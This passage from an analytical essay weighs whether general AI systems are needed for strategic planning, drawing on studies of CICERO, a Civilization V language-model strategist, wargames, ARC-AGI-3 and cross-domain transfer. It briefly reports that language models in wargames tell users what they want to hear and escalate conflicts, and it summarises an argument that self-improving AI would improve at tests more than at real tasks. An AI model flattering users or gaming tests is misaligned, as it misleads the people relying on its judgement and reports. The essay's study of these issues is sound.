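Several groups have built systems that plan strategy in complicated games. These systems often combine a language model with more specialised parts, so they look like examples of the integrator. Identifying which part sets the problem helps us judge what they show.

In the board game Diplomacy, players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and negotiate between moves. CICERO, which Meta built in 2022, uses a planner to choose moves and a language model to talk to the other players. *Large Language Models and Games* (2024) explains how the two work together. The developers trained the language model on transcripts of Diplomacy games, to which they added the moves each player seemed to intend. During a game, the planner can then pass its intended moves to the language model, which writes messages that suit them. The conversations in turn influence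 the system's moves. CICERO could match strong human players.

But neither part has to work out what the problem is, because the rules of the game define it. Players may promise each other anything, yet only their written orders change the board, and there is a short notation for every possible order. The planner can therefore pass its full intentions to the language model through a fixed interface. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, a review of 100 studies of AI in wargames, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) similarly say that CICERO was possible because negotiation has its own stage of the game and doesn't affect how the moves are resolved. In the port example, a neighbouring country might offer diesel in return for fishing rights. A planner could consider that offer only if somebody had already given it a way to represent fishing rights.

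In *Vox Deorum*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) put a language model in charge of strategy in Civilization V, a game in which players build cities, research technologies, trade and fight over hundreds of turns. They started with an existing computer player that has separate modules for strategy and tactics, and replaced the strategic modules with the language model. After each turn, the model reads a summary of the game and chooses which type of victory to aim for, which economic and military strategies to follow, and what to research next. Conventional code then moves the units and manages the cities.

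This experiment is close to the one missing from research on teams of agents, because it gives the same specialised tools to a narrow strategist and a general one. Chen and colleagues ran 2,327 full games: 919 with the original strategist controlling the player, 983 with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, and 425 with Z.ai's open model GLM-4.6. Compared with the original strategist, the win rate was about 2.7 percentage points lower with GPT-OSS-120B and 1.6 points lower with GLM-4.6, but neither difference was statistically significant. For GPT-OSS-120B, the result is consistent with anything from about six points worse to one point better.

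Replacing a narrow strategist with a much more general one made no clear difference to how often the player won, but it did change how the player won. GPT-OSS-120B was much more likely than the original code to win by conquest. The original code changed strategy 52 times per 100 turns, compared with 34 for GPT-OSS-120B and 14 for GLM-4.6. The models sometimes chose a strategy called "WinningWars", which makes a player more aggressive, while they were losing. They also wasted resources on wars with enemies too far away to matter. Both models' training data must have included a great deal about wars, but they still misjudged the ones they were in.

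There are several reasons to be cautious about the tie. Chen and colleagues used a very simple prompt, gave the models almost no memory of earlier turns, and tested fairly small open models. They expect the best commercial models to do better. The models also couldn't declare war themselves, only make the player more or less inclined to do so. Most importantly, the models chose from a menu of strategies that programmers had written for the original code. A model that thought of a new strategy had no way to use it, so broad knowledge had very little chance to help.

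Other systems for strategy games have similar limits. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) describes a StarCraft II system in which the model is prompted to use its knowledge of the game but has to express its decisions as actions from a dictionary that the designers wrote. *Terra Nova* (2025) describes a learning program that Amato and Shani built in 2010, which played Civilization IV by choosing among only four styles of play that pre-programmed code then carried out.

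Designers also decide what information each part receives, which is hard to get right. *SAGA* (2026) reports that earlier language-model players in a Civilization-like game received the entire game state in every prompt. Late in the game this came to more than 15,000 tokens (word fragments) per step, and the few relevant facts got lost among the rest. *STRATA* (2026) avoids this by dividing the work among agents for strategy, logistics and tactics. The tactical agent receives only its own units and their surroundings, while the strategic agent receives totals and compressed reports. This works if the reports include whatever turns out to matter. Designers can learn what a report needs by playing a game many times, but a government can't do this for a crisis it has never had.

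### Wargames without a list of moves

Matlin and colleagues consider wargames in which players can do things that aren't in the rules. They classify wargames by how much freedom the players and the adjudicator have. The adjudicator is the person or program that decides what happens after each move.

| | Adjudicator applies fixed rules | Adjudicator uses judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Players choose from set moves** | Chess, Go, StarCraft | Early forms of "free" Kriegsspiel, a Prussian army game |
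| **Players can express themselves freely** | Diplomacy with negotiation | Seminar wargames, Model United Nations |

Narrow methods such as search and reinforcement learning do very well in games like chess, where the moves and their effects are fixed. The games in the bottom right corner are much closer to open-ended planning. A player in a wargame about the closed port could propose asking the army to release its reservists, although no rule mentions them. The adjudicator would then have to decide whether the army would agree, how long the release would take, and how it would affect the country's defences. Matlin and colleagues say that computers could not practically handle such games until the recent arrival of capable language models.

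Intelligence agencies are already interested. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint project of the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The system uses language models to play open-ended wargames, in which people play alongside or against simulated characters.

In these games, general systems help set the problem. A player thinks of actions that nobody listed, and the adjudicator decides their effects. If researchers could show that language models do this well, it would be good evidence that a general integrator can plan in new situations, but there is little evidence so far. Matlin and colleagues argue that AI is quickly approaching human experts in strategic planning, but they also report that there is no standard way to measure this over a long game. Expert judges are expensive,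 and language models used as judges make systematic errors. Among other weaknesses, the review reports that language models tend to escalate conflicts, lose coherence over long texts, and tell users what they want to hear. It also lists predicting the effects of a move as an open research problem.

Using language models as both player and adjudicator adds another difficulty, because both may overlook the same things. If the player overlooks that trucks and generators share the diesel, and an adjudicator based on the same model does too, then in the game the trucks will arrive, the lights will stay on, and the plan will look like a success. An open-ended wargame can expose only the omissions its adjudicator notices, whereas the rules of chess expose a bad plan whether or not anyone understands why it is bad.

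### Games whose rules the player has to discover

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, covers part of this problem in a form that researchers can score exactly. It consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the objects are and how to win. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that the six games in an early version had eight to ten levels each, with new mechanics in every new level. The rules a player has learned may therefore be incomplete by the next level. Before the release, the foundation said in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that the score would make it possible to compare how many actions AI systems and people need.

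No one gives the player a list of effects, so it has to build its own description of the problem. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says this tests whether a system can adapt to "unknown unknowns" without having seen anything similar. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes the skill as forming and refining a model of an environment by exploring it.

*ARC Prize 2025* explains that the ARC Prize Foundation designs its tests to be easy for people and hard for AI. In *ARC-AGI-3*, published in March 2026, the foundation wrote that it knew of no other general test of AI agents that still left much room for improvement. Newer models have appeared since then, so this is weak evidence of how well AI systems can do now.

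Even a very high score would need careful interpretation, because a model can't play without a harness. This software passes the model what is on the screen, manages the record of earlier moves, and sends the model's actions back to the game. If the same model scored 50% with a simple harness and 90% with one that kept a better record, the difference would come from the harness.

In this invented case, the difference would show that an integrator's performance can depend a great deal on the software around its general model. That would give some support to people who expect capable systems to consist of many parts. Keeping track of what has happened is a well-defined job that a component can do without understanding the game.

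But the difference wouldn't show that the harness had worked out the rules. With either harness, a general model would have to interpret what it saw and guess how the game worked, and the better harness might only keep it from forgetting what it had learned. The difference also wouldn't show that a narrow model could do well with the same help. To test that, researchers would have to put a much narrower model in the better harness.

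It is less clear what a high score would imply about general world models. The designers tried to make knowledge of the outside world useless, so a player could in principle get a perfect score without knowing anything about ships, fuel or armies. The player would instead need the ability to build a small model of a new environment quickly. That ability may be an alternative to bringing a general world model to the problem. An integrator who had it might learn during the crisis that trucks use up the generators' diesel, instead of knowing it beforehand.

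But it would have to learn this by acting, and mistakes in a game do little harm. The early version of ARC-AGI-3 allowed up to 96,000 steps per game. A government can't close its port thousands of times to see what happens, and it might burn diesel it needs before discovering that the diesel matters. The games also show players everything on one screen and give them few controls, whereas much of the difficulty in the port example is that nobody is looking where the decisive fact is.

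### Whether general models are necessary or just convenient

An advocate of narrow tools could reply that developers put general models in these systems because they are available and easy to set up, which doesn't make them necessary. There is good evidence for the first part of this reply. Chen and colleagues got a working strategist for Civilization V from a short prompt, without training, and they estimate that a game with GPT-OSS-120B costs about $0.86. The original strategist took programmers far more effort to write, but it plays just as well as the new one. In the planning competition's domains, too, a narrow program did about as well as the best language model and cost much less to run. The reply would be convincing if the only evidence came from problems that somebody had already stated.

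The argument that narrow planners are enough is less convincing when nobody has stated the problem. In *LLM+P*, an expert supplied the description the planner needed, and in CICERO and *Vox Deorum*, the game's designers did. These people had broad knowledge, even if the software did not. A language model that writes the description is therefore often replacing a person's general knowledge. This supports the view that someone or something with general knowledge has to be involved, but not that it has to be a machine or be present during the crisis.

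An advocate could also propose that a narrow program write the planning description. The program could read the depot's fuel records and the truck company's journey logs, find that the fuel stock falls by a certain amount for every journey, and add this effect to the definition of "drive" without any information about what diesel is. This would be a modest extension of programs that helped people write planning descriptions long before language models existed, and it might find connections that an official would miss.

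The program would still only find connections between records that somebody had given it. It could discover that half the truck drivers are reservists by comparing the company's staff list with the army's, but only if it had both lists. One answer is to give it every record the government keeps, but it would then find a huge number of correlations, most of them useless, and something would have to decide which ones belong in the description. This is the philosophical problem of relevance again, though a planner could reduce it by testing which connections change the best plan. Nobody has shown whether such a system would be good enough.

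Developers use general models for this job, but that is therefore only weak evidence that narrow ones can't do it. A company that can get a language model to describe a new problem in a few minutes has little reason to spend years building a narrow program that does the same. If general models became much more expensive, or governments restricted them for safety reasons, more people would have a reason to build one.

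## Whether strategic skill carries over from one domain to another

Someone who has bargained over wages, rationed medicine and played poker may be better prepared for the closed port than someone who has done only one of these things. Supporters of a general integrator expect the same of AI, arguing that strategic problems in unrelated fields share structures, such as two sides bargaining, several users needing the same scarce supply, or one party hiding what it wants. A system trained across many fields could learn these structures and use them in a field it wasn't trained on. A team of specialists would have no member trained for the new field and no component that had learned what the old fields have in common.

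*Transfer* is an improvement in one domain that results from training in another. Advocates of narrow tools expect little of it. In their view, training mostly improves performance on tasks close to the ones a system has practised, and specialised systems outperform general ones wherever data are plentiful. A freight router trained on a million schedules would then route freight better than a general system, whose experience of poker would help it little with the task.

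Both sides can be partly right, since skill may transfer well between similar tasks and poorly between distant ones. The integrator depends mostly on transfer between distant tasks, because a new strategic situation resembles earlier ones only loosely.

### Whether general planning is a separate capacity

In a written exchange in 2021, Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed about how such general skill arises. Yudkowsky regarded GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, as a shallow memoriser of patterns. Ngo replied that memorising patterns and general intelligence lie on a continuum. He argued that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to start representing them abstractly and inferring some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds a world model.

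Much of the argument was about why humans can do science and chimpanzees can't. Ngo doubts the explanation that our ancestors at some point acquired a new way of thinking, because the two species have similar brains and separated fairly recently. He thinks chimpanzees have a good deal of general intelligence, but that evolution never selected for using it on skills like technology. Humans had a culture that preserved what earlier generations had learned, so evolution favored those who were good at learning from it. Language models are trained on the products of that culture from the beginning, so Ngo doesn't expect them to make a similar jump later.

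Yudkowsky accepted that memorising more patterns can bring more depth, but he thought systems like GPT-3 might stop improving before they reached human depth, as earlier designs had. He said he had a more detailed picture of what was missing but wouldn't publish it, because it could help someone build a dangerous system. That may be responsible, but it leaves others with little to evaluate.

Others who share his view have described the missing capacity more explicitly. One online essay divides it into two parts, the ability to build a model of any new environment and a planning procedure that can use any such model. On this account, language models have an enormous stock of fill-in-the-blank methods. They look flexible because they have so many, but they can't create a new one when none fits. The essay treats the planning procedure as something a system either has or lacks.

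A critic replied that computers have for decades been able to represent any environment, and that programmers have combined these representations with planning algorithms in many ways without causing a jump in ability. Another reader suggested that a gradual change could look like a threshold. The sum 1 + r + r² + … equals 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99, and it grows without bound when r is 1. If each insight led to r further insights on average, a steady increase in r would have modest effects for a long time and then very large ones.

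The views imply different results if developers teach a system one more narrow skill, such as negotiating fuel contracts:

- If Ngo is right, the system should also improve a little at related tasks, and this spillover should grow as its world model becomes richer.
- If general planning is a separate capacity, a system without it gains only the ability to negotiate fuel contracts. A system that has it could learn to negotiate them largely by itself, so the extra training would matter much less.
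- If the advocates of narrow tools are right, the skill stays in one tool, and the rest of the system benefits only by using that tool.

A single test can't easily separate the first two views. As the online essay concedes, a system that plays a newly invented game well may only be blending methods from similar games it has seen. But experiments can measure how far the benefits of training spread.

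### Training on mathematics alone

Mathematics is a convenient place to start because a program can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 language models trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved correspondingly in other domains. The training method seemed to matter more than the model's size or design, so they ran a controlled comparison of methods.

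They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematical problems in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model. In *reinforcement learning*, it wrote its own solutions and was rewarded when the final answer was correct. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on four benchmarks of each type. The third row gives the second row's average without a planning benchmark.

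| | Before training | Imitating solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other reasoning, without planning | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both methods improved the model's mathematics, but imitation cut its score on everyday tasks by more than half, while reinforcement learning raised it. Imitation training on solutions without extended reasoning lowered the everyday score less (29.0) but improved mathematics much less (32.3).

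The planning benchmark looks like the most relevant result for an integrator. The model's score on it rose from 10.7% to between 65% and 69% with every training method, although the model was trained only on mathematics. But 10.7% is so low that the model may often have failed to give its answer in the required form before this training, in which case much of the gain has little to do with planning. This benchmark also dominates Huan and colleagues' summary measure of transfer, which divides the average relative gain in other fields by the relative gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, the measure is about 80% with the planning benchmark and about 15% without it. Some skill carried over, but the summary measure greatly overstates how much.

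Huan and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to how much each one disturbs what the model has already learned. Reinforcement learning mostly changed how readily the model used logical words such as "but" and "so", while imitation changed many words unrelated to the task. Their measurements of the model's internal activity fit this explanation less well. On everyday tasks, activity shifted by almost the same amount under both methods (36.9 and 38.2 on their scale), yet one model improved and the other got much worse.

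### Training across six domains

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested transfer in more directions in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They collected problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, reading tables, and "simulation", which mainly means predicting a program's output without running it. They used reinforcement learning to train models on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, and then on all 18,000 together.

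The model improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the training problems came from other domains. It improved much less at logic, simulation and tables unless it was trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training in any domain helped the model use what it had already learned, which included a great deal of mathematics, code and science but far fewer logic grids. Hard tasks benefited less than easy ones, even within mathematics and programming.

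If this explanation is right, it is a problem for both sides, because strategic skill does transfer but transfers best where the model already has plenty of relevant knowledge. A closed port involves familiar subjects, such as trucks and fuel, in a combination that few people have written about. The experiment doesn't show whether the familiarity of the subjects or the rarity of the combination matters more.

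Training on the mixture did as well as training on the target domain alone, and sometimes better. The mixture included the same 3,000 target-domain problems plus 15,000 others, so the extra breadth did no harm. This doesn't show that 3,000 varied problems would have been as useful as 3,000 from the target domain. *GlyphBench* (2026) also reports that a single model can improve at 100 game tasks with different rules at the same time.

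Cheng and colleagues then trained larger models on their full collection and compared them with models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics. The table compares two 32-billion-parameter models that started from the same base.

| Benchmark | Trained on six domains | Trained mainly on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 34.9% | 47.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 50.6% | 55.7% |
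| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.3% | 22.0% |
| Logic grids (Zebra Puzzle) | 45.2% | 0.5% |
| Reading tables (HiTab) | 82.0% | 63.3% |
| Average of 17 benchmarks | 54.2% | 47.5% |

The specialist clearly won in its own field, as advocates of narrow tools would predict, and also did better in science, but it could hardly solve logic grids. The two models differed in their training procedures as well as their data, so breadth may not explain the whole difference. Another experiment shows more directly that specialisation can weaken performance in other areas. When Cheng and colleagues trained a smaller model on only the harder mathematical problems instead of problems of all levels, its score in competition mathematics rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on an easy programming test fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

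### Bargaining, bluffing and hidden roles

None of those tasks has an opponent. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between games in which some players hide which team they are on. In Werewolves, for example, two of the six players are secretly werewolves, and the others have to identify them through discussion and vote them out. The rules decide who wins, so the researchers could train a model on results without having anyone judge its conversation.

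Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on Werewolves and two similar games, first by having it imitate winning players and then by reinforcement learning. They tested it against a stronger model, Gemma-3-27B, on those games and on three others with hidden roles. The table shows how often each model won.

| | Three trained games | Three new games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 33% | 39% |
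| After imitation | 57% | 40% |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 81% | 54% |
| After 240 steps | 86% | 45% |
| Second run, after 180 steps | 81% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini, without this training | 64% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, without this training | 58% | 58% |

The first run is good evidence that strategic skill can carry over. But the second run did just as well on the trained games, and by the same point it had lost all of its improvement on the new ones. He and colleagues chose to report the first run at 180 steps because it did best on the new games there, so 54% is an optimistic figure. Ten shorter runs without this selection averaged 46%. Further training made the model better at the games it practised but worse at the others, so developers who watched only the trained games would have missed the decline.

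The last two rows support both sides of the dispute. After training, the small model beat much more general models at the games it had practised, but it did no better than them at new games. A specialist's lead can therefore disappear even when the new task is closely related to the old one.

Some skills also carried over better than others. On the majority team, the trained model shared information more openly and coordinated its votes, which helped against an opponent it had never met. Its win rate there, over all six games, rose from 41% after imitation to 57%. On the hidden team, its win rate rose from 52% to 74% against the opponent it had trained with, but stayed at 37.5% against the new one. It had apparently learned to deceive one particular model. This is discouraging for an integrator that must deal with a hostile neighbour, because the neighbour won't have taken part in the training.

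He and colleagues also entered their trained models in a tournament of 17 games of several types. Most of the improvement was in games with hidden roles. Two of the three model sizes also improved at bargaining, which is the kind of transfer between different strategic problems that supporters of a general integrator predict. Performance in games of bluffing and broader social strategy didn't change significantly.

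*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) covers six two-party tasks, including haggling over a price, negotiating a job contract and scheduling a meeting. In each, an agent must reason about someone whose aims it can't see, protect its own side's information and decide when to concede. According to He and colleagues, training on one task helped another most when the two interactions had a similar structure. This supports the idea that shared structure causes transfer, and the prediction that transfer weakens as the structures diverge.

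*Strat-Reasoner* (2026) reports that training on tic-tac-toe helps with Connect Four, a similar game, and that training on a very simple form of poker helps with a more complicated one. *Stratagem* (2026) compares training on one game with training on several. Training on several gave the best score on six of nine benchmarks, including a gain of 6.7 percentage points in competition mathematics, while training on one game did better where that game's skills matched the benchmark. Going from games to mathematics is a bigger step than going from one card game to another, but the closed port lacks both the complete statement and the checkable answer that a mathematics problem has.

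### Specialists that start as generalists

When Drexler published his services model in 2019, many readers imagined that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. In 2023, one of those readers argued that this had changed with *foundation models*, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks with little extra training.

Suppose training a specialist from nothing costs $1 trillion, while training a foundation model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. For one task, the two approaches cost the same. For ten tasks, training separate specialists costs $10 trillion, while adapting a foundation model costs $1.009 trillion in total. Developers would still make specialists, because smaller models are cheaper to run and a model can be shrunk after it is adapted. But most of these specialists would come from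 the same foundation model and might share its faults.

A specialist of this kind, like the language-model agents in the team experiments, has a narrow use but still has broad knowledge. Further training may narrow that knowledge. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, imitation training made a model much worse at everyday tasks, but poor answers don't prove that the knowledge is gone. Later training or a different prompt might bring it back. Shrinking a model may remove knowledge more thoroughly, but someone would have to check what was left. The experts in a mixture-of-experts network don't correspond to fields of knowledge, so they don't show whether a specialist needs broad knowledge either.

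Specialists can also be a step toward a more general system. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* first trains a specialist for each of its six tasks, then combines the specialists into one model that can do all of them. If specialists are easy to combine, a government that bought a set of adapted specialists for safety reasons would be relying on nobody combining them.

For the port, an adapted freight model may be preferable to a narrow router. If its interface allowed free text, the adapted model could add a note that the schedule will exhaust the diesel. But the note would come from the model's broad training, so this success would be evidence for the value of general knowledge, not for narrow tools.

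### Skills that are hard to practise

Reed (2026) disputes the argument that once AI can do AI research, it will quickly build successors that are superhuman at everything else, including strategy. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, he argues that AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre would get better at tests without getting correspondingly better at the tasks the tests stand for. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

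Reed starts from the claim that models become good at what they practise. Programming is easy to practise because published code is itself a record of the work. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the job step by step. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. His example is Dominion, a card game that the language model Claude could write about well but didn't play very well. That example may already be out of date.

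Reed also answers several objections. One is that better algorithms will learn from much less data. He replies that this doesn't help when the relevant data don't exist. Another is that AI systems could practise in simulations. Reed replies that they couldn't tell whether a simulation was accurate in a field they didn't understand, and that some facts, such as how buyers will react to a product that isn't yet on sale, come into existence only when people act. A third objection is that AI researchers could invent a system that learns very quickly after its release. Reed doubts they could identify the best learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on.

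His reply about simulations is more convincing for some parts of strategy than for others. A simulator can model trucks burning diesel quite accurately if its designers have included fuel. It is much harder to simulate what the neighbouring country will demand for a tanker of diesel, because its government may not have decided. Reed gives the example of playing the board game Twilight Imperium, where he prepares for weeks and his plans fail within minutes of meeting the other players.

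The main reply to this kind of argument is that models already generalise further than it implies. A commenter on the newsletter Interconnects, replying to an earlier version of the argument, wrote that many current abilities come from reasonably distant generalisation and that this will probably continue. AI systems could also practise parts of research that have measurable results, such as predicting how a training run will turn out. Reed considers the evidence for wide generalisation from reinforcement learning weak. The results on hidden-role games fall between these positions, since skill carried over to new games, but unreliably and not very far.

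Even if Reed is right, his argument doesn't favour narrow tools in a new crisis. A tool specialised in port closures would need records of port closures, and there are few. When nobody can practise the task itself, any useful skill has to come from other tasks. His argument does suggest that broad training has to include experience of real negotiations, shortages and rivals, and that getting better at AI research is not a substitute for that experience.

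### Broad training as a help and as a requirement

The experiments give fairly good evidence that broad training helps. It widened the range of tasks a model could do, usually with little loss on any one of them, and sometimes improved performance on tasks the model hadn't practised. The evidence that an integrator needs broad training is much weaker.

One reason is that none of these experiments included a system that was narrow from the start. Even the model whose further training was limited to mathematics had first been trained on a large amount of general text. The experiments therefore compare broad models given narrow further training with broad models given broader further training. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that the initial training on general text accounts for much of the transfer, but they didn't test this by removing it. The theorem about changed environments doesn't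 fill this gap, because it concerns the causal knowledge an adaptable agent must end up with, not the range of tasks it trained on.

If the transfer argument is right, one broadly trained system should beat several specialists combined, but these experiments only compare single models with each other. The mathematics model in Cheng and colleagues' comparison failed at logic grids, but a simple program could have sent those puzzles to a dedicated solver. Such routing works whenever someone has foreseen the kind of problem, which is also when data for training a specialist are easiest to get.

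A fairer test would train one model on bargaining, rationing and deception, train three specialists on the same data, and give the specialists a simple program to combine their advice. Both systems would then play games that mix the three problems in ways neither had seen. If the single model won by a margin that grew with every field added to its training, that would support Ngo's account and greatly strengthen the case for a general integrator. That case would still rest on efficiency and competition rather than necessity, because a better way of combining the specialists might close the gap.
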